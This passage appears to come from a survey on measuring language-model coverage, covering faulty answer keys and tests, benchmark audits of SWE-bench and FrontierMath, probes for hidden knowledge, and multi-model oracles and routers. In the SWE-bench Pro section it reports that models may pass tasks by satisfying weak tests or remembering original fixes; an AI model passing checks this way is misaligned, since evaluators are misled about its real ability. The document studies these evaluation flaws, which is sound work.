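Some rejected solutions are more than guesses. Another problem asked for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct tried the obvious extreme case, checked that it met the condition and correctly answered 17, but never showed that no other case gives more. That gap would lose marks in an exam, but the model did much more than pick a common number. The share of solutions judged invalid therefore depends on how strict the readers are, and evaluators should publish their criteria with it. Some researchers debating what reinforcement learning adds to a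 model use a version of coverage called CoT-Pass@K, which counts only replies with both a correct answer and valid reasoning.

### Faulty keys and tests

A grading error can reverse a comparison between models, as it did on the GSM8K problem with the wrong answer in its key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so this was the only problem in the sample that it did not "solve". The weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave that wrong answer at least three times and got credit for it.

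Tests for code have similar faults. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct, and some of these solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Others have automatically generated inputs that break the problem's rules. In SWE-bench Lite, they found 11.3% of the problems had "flaky" tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. Their coverage results were similar when they excluded these problems.

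In 2026, audits found much larger faults in benchmarks for the strongest models. The first was OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software issues that engineers had already screened for unfair tests in 2024. OpenAI took the 138 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

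| Fault | Share of the 138 issues |
|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the description does not mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to issues that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark, though the other 362 may have faults too. Choosing issues this way also makes it easier to find correct programs that the tests reject than wrong programs that they accept.

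But OpenAI also found a source of inflated scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one Django issue, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text, so they had seen at least some of the benchmark in training. A remembered fix passes the tests, and neither the guessing baseline nor a code review would expose it.

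OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

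Some of these faults let incomplete programs pass. Tests that barely check the requested feature were the most common fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. The model may have passed them by satisfying weak tests, guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original solution.

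Mathematics benchmarks written by experts are not immune. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the figure was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
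|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The update raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's summary of Epoch AI's posts. GPT-5's 46% over 32 runs comes from the uncorrected set, so some of the problems it failed every time may have had the wrong answer in the key.

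Grading errors do not average out with more sampling. If the answer key contains a wrong number, a model that always gives the right one will be marked wrong every time. If a test accepts some wrong programs, each new sample is another chance to produce one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* also argues that when tests are used to select an answer, resampling cannot lower the probability that a test accepts wrong code.

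### Correcting a coverage figure

In a hypothetical test, a model answers each of 200 short-answer mathematics problems 100 times. The grader accepts at least one reply on 160 problems, so the raw pass@100 is 80%.

The evaluator should check the answer key first, because everything else relies on it. Experts need to check solved problems as well as unsolved ones, since auditing only the failures can only raise the score. Suppose they find 18 wrong answers in the key. Regrading the stored replies adds six problems that the model had solved and removes three where it had matched a wrong answer in the key. The number of problems counted as solved is now 163, or 81.5%.

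The next step is to calculate how many problems guessing would solve with the same number of attempts. Suppose the 100 most common answers in a separate training set include the correct answers to 90 of the 200 problems, or 45%. Even if the model solved all 90, it also solved at least 73 of the other 110. If it had solved only 85 problems in total, coverage alone would be no evidence of mathematical ability.

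Then someone reads the reasoning. A problem still counts if at least one accepted reply is sound, so the reader can stop at the first sound one. Suppose 120 problems have ten or more accepted replies and 43 have fewer. The reader soon finds a sound solution to each of the 120, but finds one for only 26 of the other 43, even after reading every accepted reply. That leaves 146 problems, or 73%. If there are too many replies to read, the reader can check a random sample that includes plenty of problems with few accepted replies, and report the result with a margin of error.

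Subtracting the guessing baseline from the 73% as well would be a mistake, because the reader has already excluded lucky guesses for lacking sound reasoning. If the replies contained only final answers, there would be no reasoning to check, and the evaluator could report the normalised coverage instead. Here that is (0.815 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 66%.

How much each correction matters depends on the task. Guessing is the main concern for multiple-choice questions and for factual questions with few plausible answers. It also matters on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Reading the reasoning is most worthwhile for hard mathematics problems with short answers, especially when only a few percent of replies are correct.

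Guessing almost never produces a working program, and a program that works is useful whatever reasoning led to it, so evaluators should focus on checking the tests. They can run the tests several times on the reference solution to find flaky ones, try them on other correct programs to find those that are too strict, and read a sample of accepted programs to find those that are too lax. On FrontierMath, where Epoch AI considers lucky guesses rare, errors in the answer key were a bigger problem.

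Lean's proof checker verifies every step of a proof, so a Lean proof needs neither a guessing baseline nor a person to check its steps. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Wang and colleagues regard translating problems into formal statements as a major obstacle to using formal proofs more widely.

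## Testing whether the model knows the answer

Suppose a model names the correct spouse of a little-known person in one reply out of 100. A blind guess among billions of people would almost never be right, so the model probably didn't get the answer by chance. But the other 99 replies were wrong, and most people would hesitate to say the model knows whom this person married.

Researchers use several tests of knowledge. In the loosest, the model only has to produce the answer. In others, it has to rank the answer above plausible wrong ones, give it across different wordings of the question, or justify it. A model can pass one test and fail the rest, so anyone who claims that a model "knows" something should say which test it passed.

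### What philosophers require

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Four of them require belief, which for a model means high confidence in a statement compared with its alternatives. The last column below applies each definition to the spouse example.

| Definition | What the model needs | One correct reply in 100 |
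|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | Confidence in a true answer and in everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it | Fails if the model has more confidence in another answer |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | Confidence in a true answer, and a justification such as sound reasoning or a source in the training data | Fails without confidence, even if the reply gives a good reason |
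| Knowledge as a basic concept (Williamson) | The answer is in the model's store of knowledge | Passes if the store includes everything the model says |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | Confidence in a true answer that comes only from aiming at the truth | Depends partly on whether recall or guessing produced the reply |
| Successful prediction (Austin) | Confidence in a true answer, and mostly correct answers to relevant related questions | Cannot be settled without asking the related questions |

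If a model counts as knowing everything it says, then a model that gives several answers about who someone's spouse is knows the correct one and also "knows" all the wrong ones. Fierro and colleagues advise against this definition, and 84% of the philosophers they surveyed disagreed with it. Definitions based on justification and intellectual virtue had the most support among the 105 respondents, most of whom were philosophers or computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists.

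Even when a model answers correctly, whether it counts as knowing the answer can depend on the definition of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not meet the true-belief definition. It meets the justified-belief definition because it could give a step-by-step explanation of which features make the platypus a mammal despite the exceptions. It also meets the prediction definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is correct for nearly all mammals.

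An isolated fact, such as the name of a stranger's spouse, is harder to justify because it can't be derived by reasoning. The best justification would be a reliable document in the training data. But according to *LUMOS* (2026), researchers who test models' outputs or internal states rarely check what the models saw in training.

### Ranking the right answer above the wrong ones

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measures a model's knowledge of the answer to a question by collecting plausible answers and using the model to score each one. The measure, K, is the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

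With one correct answer and four wrong ones, there are four pairs. If the correct answer scores second highest, it outranks three of the four wrong ones, so K is 3/4. If it scores highest, K is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call full knowledge. Random scores would give a K of 1/2 on average. The full definition also averages K over all wordings of the question.

The result depends on the score. *External* scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. The simplest is the probability of generating the answer. Another is P(True), which requires the model to judge an answer without having to generate it. To calculate P(True), the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability that the model assigns to the "correct" option.

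An *internal* score can also use the model's hidden states, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct. They say that a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks its answers significantly better than every external score does.

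One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's scores were:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
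| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, which does not count as a correct ranking. The probability of generating "Volvo" is about one in 100, as in the spouse example, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe still ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

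### Known but never sampled

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These facts are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. Each model answered each question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, and another language model compared the answers with the key. If the answer in the key had not appeared, the researchers added it to the list of candidates.

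The probe had a higher K than the best external score, which was always P(True), for every model and type of question. The probe's K was 40% higher on average, so if P(True) had a K of 0.50, the probe's would be 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because P(True) worked well on it.

P(True) is also the fairest comparison. The model generated the wrong candidates, so they tend to have a high probability of generation, while an answer the researchers had to add almost always has a low one. The probability of generation therefore ranks most added answers low.

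For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that no correct answer had appeared in any form and that the model had less than a 1% probability of generating the answer in the key. On these questions, coverage at 1,000 samples misses the knowledge that the probe seems to find.

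Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose an answer from the samples. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common answer | 22.0% |
| Highest probability of generation | 22.3% |
| Probe | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
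| Oracle, choosing from the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improves on greedy decoding by 12% in relative terms but only 2.5 percentage points, and it leaves a selection gap of about 21 points. If the true answer were always among the candidates, the gain would be 53%. Someone would have to supply that answer, so this is not a usable method, but it indicates how much accuracy the models lose by failing to generate answers they know.

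### Does the probe find knowledge or add it?

The probe cannot have memorised the test answers, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps between the training and test facts. Training on 1,000 questions worked almost as well, which suggests that the probe learned a general pattern rather than a collection of facts.

But that pattern may not reflect knowledge of the subject. For each training question, the correct example was the model's greedy answer, which had to match the key exactly, while the wrong example was sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd replies. The probe may have partly learned to prefer answers that look like tidy database entries, which would favor the true answers the researchers added to the test, since those came from a database. Adding wrong candidates that are correct answers to other questions of the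 same type would help rule this out.

Probes may rely on such shortcuts. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random correct example scores higher than a random incorrect one. For a four-billion-parameter model under strict grading, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. *GRADE* (2026) reports that hidden states also change with the length and style of the input, even when these are unrelated to the knowledge needed.

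Villuri and colleagues' main experiment suggests that much "hidden" knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe trained on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964, while the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO, which needed no training, reached 0.887. The model scored YES above NO for every conclusion, but generally by a wider margin for the valid ones. Requiring a wider margin for a YES raised accuracy to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

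In *Inside-Out*, K depends only on the order of the answers, which stays the same if you add the same amount to every score, so a badly placed cut-off cannot explain the result. The probe also beat P(True), which rises and falls with a difference between two output scores, much like the one Villuri and colleagues used. Villuri and colleagues also tested very different tasks, artificial logic and maze problems rather than recall of facts.

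Another of their findings is more of a problem for *Inside-Out*. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, some larger models ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards. *Inside-Out*'s prompt for P(True) asks the model to choose between the letters A and B, so a prompt with words might have produced a better ranking and a smaller gap. *Inside-Out* also defines hidden knowledge as present only when an internal score beats every external score, and an experiment can test only a few.

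Probes do not always find a strong signal of knowledge, though. In one of Villuri and colleagues' maze tasks, the model had to judge whether a path of four to six moves ended at a given position. The AUC was 0.54 for the output scores and 0.58 for the probe, both close to chance.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tests whether a model's own hidden states predict its success better than another model's do. The probes used hidden states from the question alone to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. On complete test sets, another model's hidden states were usually just as useful, probably because the same questions were hard for both models. But on questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The models had seven to nine billion parameters.

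This test predicts whether a model will succeed, but it doesn't identify which candidate is correct. K is less affected by differences in difficulty between questions because it compares answers to the same question. The modest advantage on factual questions suggests that hidden states contain some information about a model's own memory.

### Does ranking amount to knowing?

Even if the probe reads the model accurately, a K of 1 shows only that the true answer scored higher than the wrong answers on the list. A model could rank the true answer first by elimination. If it encodes that every other candidate married someone else, the correct spouse will come first even if the model has no record of the right marriage.

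A correct ranking can also come with low confidence. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" a score of 0.080. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have rejected all six answers. K is still 1 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The experiment also tested less than the definition requires. To keep the experiment manageable, Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so "full knowledge" here means a perfect ranking under that wording. They also did not test related facts, though they acknowledge that someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should arguably also know that Paris is in France.

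A high K is therefore better evidence of recognition than of recall. People often recognise a name they could not have come up with, and on a multiple-choice exam they get credit for it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test between the two, in which the model gets only the first token of the correct answer and has to produce the rest. For comparison, the test also uses misleading first tokens from wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand. This helps to separate real recall from the effect of any plausible hint.

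### Facts that need the right context

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did not use probes, so they could test commercial models whose hidden states are not public. They asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each in several ways, with eight replies per question.

One paper distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. In its test for encoding, the model sees the Wikipedia text leading up to a missing name, usually about 100 words, and either continues the text or answers a question about the name. The model counts as encoding the fact if it is right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks.

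A model counts as knowing the fact only if it answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the Wikipedia text. Two differently worded questions ask for the name that comes later in the text, and two ask for the name that comes first. A model might say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that gives the correct answer to each question only once in 100 replies would fail all four.

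GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without step-by-step reasoning. So most of the facts they failed to recall were ones they could reproduce in the original context.

Rewording the question did not significantly affect recall, but reversing it did. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when it did not. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the model could recognise many answers that it failed to produce. Rarity had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but recalled only 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts, respectively.

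Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts like these, which the right prompt would bring out. That could explain why some answers never appeared in 1,000 samples, since all of them came from a single prompt. But their encoding test may overestimate how much models have encoded. A 100-word passage can help a model work out a name as well as remember it, although they tried to choose names that a reader could not guess from the passage. The test also draws on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to train their models on, so encoding rates may be lower for more obscure material.

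### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Calderon and colleagues then let the models reason before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recalled all but 11–12% of the facts. By reasoning, the models designed for it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they did not encode. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored.

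It is less obvious why reasoning should help with facts that can't be deduced, such as where a band first played. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The study used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and a selection from EntityQuestions, and measured coverage with up to 100 samples.

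Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both sets. At larger numbers of samples, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's coverage on SimpleQA-Verified. Some facts missing from 100 direct replies therefore appear when the same model reasons first.

More varied guessing could in principle produce the same result, but it would also make models less consistent. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning models became more consistent, with a larger share of correct replies to the same question. Accuracy on the first reply also rose.

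*Thinking to Recall* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify two causes. The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This text contains no information, but accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. One repetition helped less than many, so the gain does not come only from switching the model into reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, coverage improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then declined, and never reached the level achieved with real reasoning.

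The second cause is that related facts act as cues. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in coverage. In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly. It correctly answered Birendra when the prompt listed the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when the prompt contained meaningless text of similar length instead.

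The cues can also mislead. On EntityQuestions, replies whose reasoning contained only correct facts gave the right final answer 71.1% of the time, compared with 32.2% for replies with at least one false fact. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. But even among replies to the same question, those with false facts were less often right. In the researchers' simulation, choosing only reasoning with correct facts raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%.

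The benefit varies a lot with the model and the method. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved recall by only 1.1% on one set of trivia questions and 1.3% on another. That model reasons by default, so these gains show only the effect of the extra instruction. Calderon and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning led to more false statements.

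### Recalling a fact and solving a problem

A correct answer among the samples is not enough evidence that a model knows a fact. In *Inside-Out*, the samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked one for only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing on some of the questions where the probe missed a correct answer. A model that correctly names a person's spouse once in 100 replies probably has some information about the marriage, but by most of the definitions above it does not know whom the person married.

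A model can know an answer without producing it in a given set of samples. The best evidence for this comes from the experiments with reasoning, because they don't depend on a probe. If a model misses a fact in 100 direct replies and then gives it reliably after reasoning, the direct replies were a poor test of what it knew. The evidence is weaker for a fact that no prompt or reasoning has ever brought out, because it comes only from the probe, and the doubts about shortcuts and elimination fully apply.

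Unlike recalling a fact, solving a problem does not require the model to have stored the answer. The model can construct a proof or a program that was not in its training data. The steps of a valid proof justify its conclusion, so one valid proof among the samples is enough. The list of nine kings helped Gemini retrieve the name of the tenth, but it is not evidence that the tenth king was Birendra. Similarly, a user with ten different names for somebody's spouse has to find a source outside the model.

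## Measuring what several models cover together

A second model may correctly answer a question that the first one missed. Comparisons of many models often include an oracle that gets credit for a question if any of the models answered it correctly, and its score is usually well above the best model's. Sending each question to the right model would not necessarily close this gap, because part of it comes from giving the oracle several attempts per question, and part can come from luck in the recorded replies.

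### Union, single-commit ceiling and premium

Suppose three models answer a question correctly with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If each replies once, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.776. The event that at least one of several models answers correctly is called the *union*.

A *router* is a program that picks one model for each question before seeing any reply. Even a perfect router cannot beat 0.6 here, because it commits to a single reply and the best model is right only 60% of the time. The *single-commit ceiling* is the highest success rate among the models on a question, averaged over all the questions in a benchmark. The *premium* is the union minus this ceiling, in this case 0.176. If p* is the best model's success rate and the p_m are those of the other models, then

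premium = (1 − p*)[1 − ∏(1 − p_m)]

This is the probability that the best model fails, 0.4, multiplied by the probability that at least one of the others succeeds, 0.44.

To benefit from the models' combined coverage, a user needs three calls instead of one and some way to recognise the correct reply. The user could also ask the first model three times. If each call independently fails with probability 0.4, the chance of at least one correct reply is 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936. So a correct answer from one of the models shows only that the pool can reach it in that many attempts, not that the models have different strengths or that a router would have picked the one that succeeded.

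A second invented question shows where a router can help:

| | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Single-commit ceiling | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Union | 0.776 | 0.856 | 0.816 |

The union is 26.6 points above Model 2, the best single model. A perfect router would gain 15 of those points by sending Question A to Model 1 and Question B to Model 2. The other 11.6 points are the premium, which no router can gain. Three samples from Model 2 alone would give an average of 0.825, slightly more than the union, even though Model 2 is the weaker model on Question A.

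These unions assume that the models' replies are independent. In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) proves that if only the success rates are known, the union can be anywhere from the highest rate to the sum of the rates, capped at 1. For rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the union is 0.6 if the weaker models succeed only when the best one does, and 1 if the three models' successes overlap as little as possible.

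When models run separately, each with its own random draws, their outcomes on any given question are independent, so the product formula applies. It would not apply if every model's sampler used the same random numbers. The formula still holds when models tend to fail on the same questions, because it uses each model's success rate on the given question, and those rates are all low when the question is hard.

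### Weak and strong pools

Chen applied these definitions to stored replies from 11 small open models, with 30 replies per model to each question. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and GPQA-Diamond:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 198 |
| Single-commit ceiling | 99.0% | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| Union | 99.4% | 91.3% | 87.8% |
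| Premium, in points | 0.37 | 3.54 | 5.10 |
| Premiums compatible with the same success rates | 0–0.47 | 0–4.79 | 0–7.74 |
| Questions with a premium above zero | 13 | 113 | 73 |

On GSM8K, the best single model averaged 96.3%, so the estimated headroom for a perfect router was only 2.7 points, and the premium added only 0.4 points. GPQA-Diamond had the largest premium because more of its questions had one. Among questions with a premium, the average was about 14 points on both benchmarks.

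The premium depends heavily on which models are in the pool. On GPQA-Diamond, a pool of three sizes of Qwen2.5 had a premium of only 0.55 points, while the best choice of six models had a premium of 9.63 points. Adding a model never lowers the union but can lower the premium, because a strong new model raises the ceiling. For example, two models with success rates of 0.5 have a premium of 0.25, and adding a model that is always right reduces it to zero.

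The premium also depends on how replies are graded. When Chen rescored the same GPQA-Diamond replies with other automatic graders, the premium rose to as much as 6.63 points. Human readers checked 30 of these replies and reached definite agreement on only 11. The grader agreed with them on all 11.

Chen's *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (November 2026) repeats the measurement on MATH-500 with stronger models. Two of them, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano (9 billion parameters) and Nemotron Super (49 billion), reason at length before answering, and each got 96.1% of its replies right. The third, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, got 76.2%. The premium ranged from 0.215 points for Llama and Super to 0.588 for all three. The ceiling for all three was 97.4%, so even a router with access to every estimated success rate would have beaten Nano alone by only 1.27 points.

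Chen also compared calling different models with calling the same model again:

| Calls per problem | Models called | At least one correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nano twice | 97.54% |
| 2 | Super twice | 97.27% |
| 2 | Nano and Super | 97.70% |
| 3 | Nano three times | 97.99% |
| 3 | Super three times | 97.62% |
| 3 | Nano, Super and Llama | 97.99% |

Three samples from Nano did as well as one from each model. Nano also took about a fifth of Super's time to produce the same number of replies. But resampling doesn't make a weak model match a strong one. Llama reached only 91.0% with all 30 of its replies, less than Nano achieved with one.

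The premium for the three-model pool was about a sixth of the 3.54-point premium for the 11 small models on the same problems. Stronger models probably explain part of the drop, since a model that is nearly always right leaves little for others to add. But Chen also changed the number of models, the temperature and the maximum reply length. MATH-500 is now too easy to show what strong models could add to each other on harder questions, and the November report did not include GPQA-Diamond.

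Chen wrote both manuscripts alone, so neither is an independent check on the other. The July study used old replies, and Chen had not recorded the exact model version for all of them. He also developed two of the graders after looking at some of the outputs. For the November report, he fixed the procedure in advance, though before scoring any replies he dropped a fourth planned model because it ran too slowly.

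### How luck creates a gap

The ceiling depends on the models' true success rates, which evaluators must estimate from a limited number of replies. If they take the highest estimate for each question, they favour whichever model got lucky on it. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

If two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the ceiling for a router that picks between them is 50%, the same as using either model alone. But if an evaluator records one reply per model, at least one reply will be correct on about 75% of the questions. That 75% is both the observed union and the estimated ceiling, because the two are always equal when there is only one reply per model. The evaluator therefore can't tell from these data how much of the gap between the best single model and the union a router could close.

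Such an estimate is also unstable. Chen's November data contain 30 replies per problem, so he calculated the oracle's score for Llama and Super 30 times, each time using one reply from each model. The scores ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%. Based on all 30 replies, the headroom for a router was only 0.58 points.

More replies reduce the bias but do not remove it, even at 30 per model. The bias inflates the ceiling, so at least on average it makes the headroom look too large and the premium too small.

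In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) test how much of an apparent gap could be due to luck. They trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text, on the same 400 geometry problems. The training runs differed only in their random seed, so there was little reason to expect the models to specialise. Each model then answered 240 new problems, 16 times each.

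With a threshold of 0.10, Cover@τ, the reliability-threshold measure described earlier, counts a problem as solved if at least two of the 16 replies are correct. By this measure, choosing the best model for each problem raised the share of problems solved by 11.3 percentage points over the best single model.

To estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, Cakiroglu and colleagues pooled the 80 correct and incorrect marks for each problem and randomly redistributed them among the five models, 16 to each. This keeps each problem's difficulty but removes any real difference between the models. In one illustration, 10 of the 80 replies to a problem were correct, and one model gave four of them, twice its equal share. Random redistribution often gives some model four or more. Over 2,000 redistributions, the average gap was 0.096, so chance alone produced most of the observed gap of 0.113.

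The remaining 0.017 was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). A second version of the test, which also preserved each model's total number of correct replies, gave a similar result. Another check used eight of each model's replies to choose the best model for each problem, then scored that model on its other eight. The gap shrank to 0.020. With 64 new replies per model, the gap was 0.058, and chance reproduced 0.047.

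The five models may still have differed on some problems, because the test can miss a small advantage. In simulations with a true gap of about 0.05, it detected the difference only half the time with 16 replies per model, but 90% of the time with 64. The test needs only stored replies, so it makes sense to run it before building a router.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, find that a real gap can remain after correcting for luck. They tested 21 models from many developers on 16 benchmarks, with ten replies per question. Without correction, the winner's curse inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. They estimated the true ceiling partly by extrapolating to more replies and partly with a statistical model of question difficulty, topics and each model's strengths.

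After correction, the ceiling averaged 88.8% over the 16 benchmarks, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the best model scored 40.8% and the ceiling was 49.0%. Models from different developers have different training data, so they plausibly differ from one another more than five copies of the same model do.

The 82% in the paper's full title is the reduction in errors if a perfect, free judge could also pick from several replies by every model. The reduction from choosing a model in advance is 54%. The corrected figures are still estimates, because the simplest extrapolation needs about 50 replies per question rather than ten, according to Fowler and colleagues' own analysis. Most of the authors work at Martian, which develops routers.

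Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, claim even larger benefits for pools drawn from 71 open models, but they choose the model for each text after seeing which one predicted it best. They stress that no real system can do this. They also measure how well the models predict text, which is weak evidence of how often a router would get a correct answer.

### When a router pays off

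A router can change the result only on questions where the choice of model matters. Cakiroglu and colleagues work out how accurate it must be on those. Let D be the share of problems that some of the models solve and others don't, again counting a problem as solved if the success rate reaches the threshold. Let L be the gap between the best choice on every problem and the best single model. If the router picks a model that falls short on a fraction e of the disputed problems, its gain over the best single model is L − D·e. It therefore beats that model only if

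e < L / D

For the five geometry models, D was 0.233 and L was 0.113, so a router had to choose wrongly on less than 48.2% of the disputed problems to beat the best single model. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained three simple routers on the text of the problems, and their error rates were 51.8%, 50.0% and 41.1%. The first two did slightly worse than the best single model and the third did 1.7 points better, but none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

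Next, they trained models that really did specialise. One model trained on a larger set of geometry problems and the other on MathVista, a collection of mathematics problems with images. Both trained for three times as many steps as before. Each was now better on its own subject:

| | Geometry problems | MathVista problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on geometry | 45.2% | 64.4% |
| Trained on MathVista | 38.8% | 67.8% |

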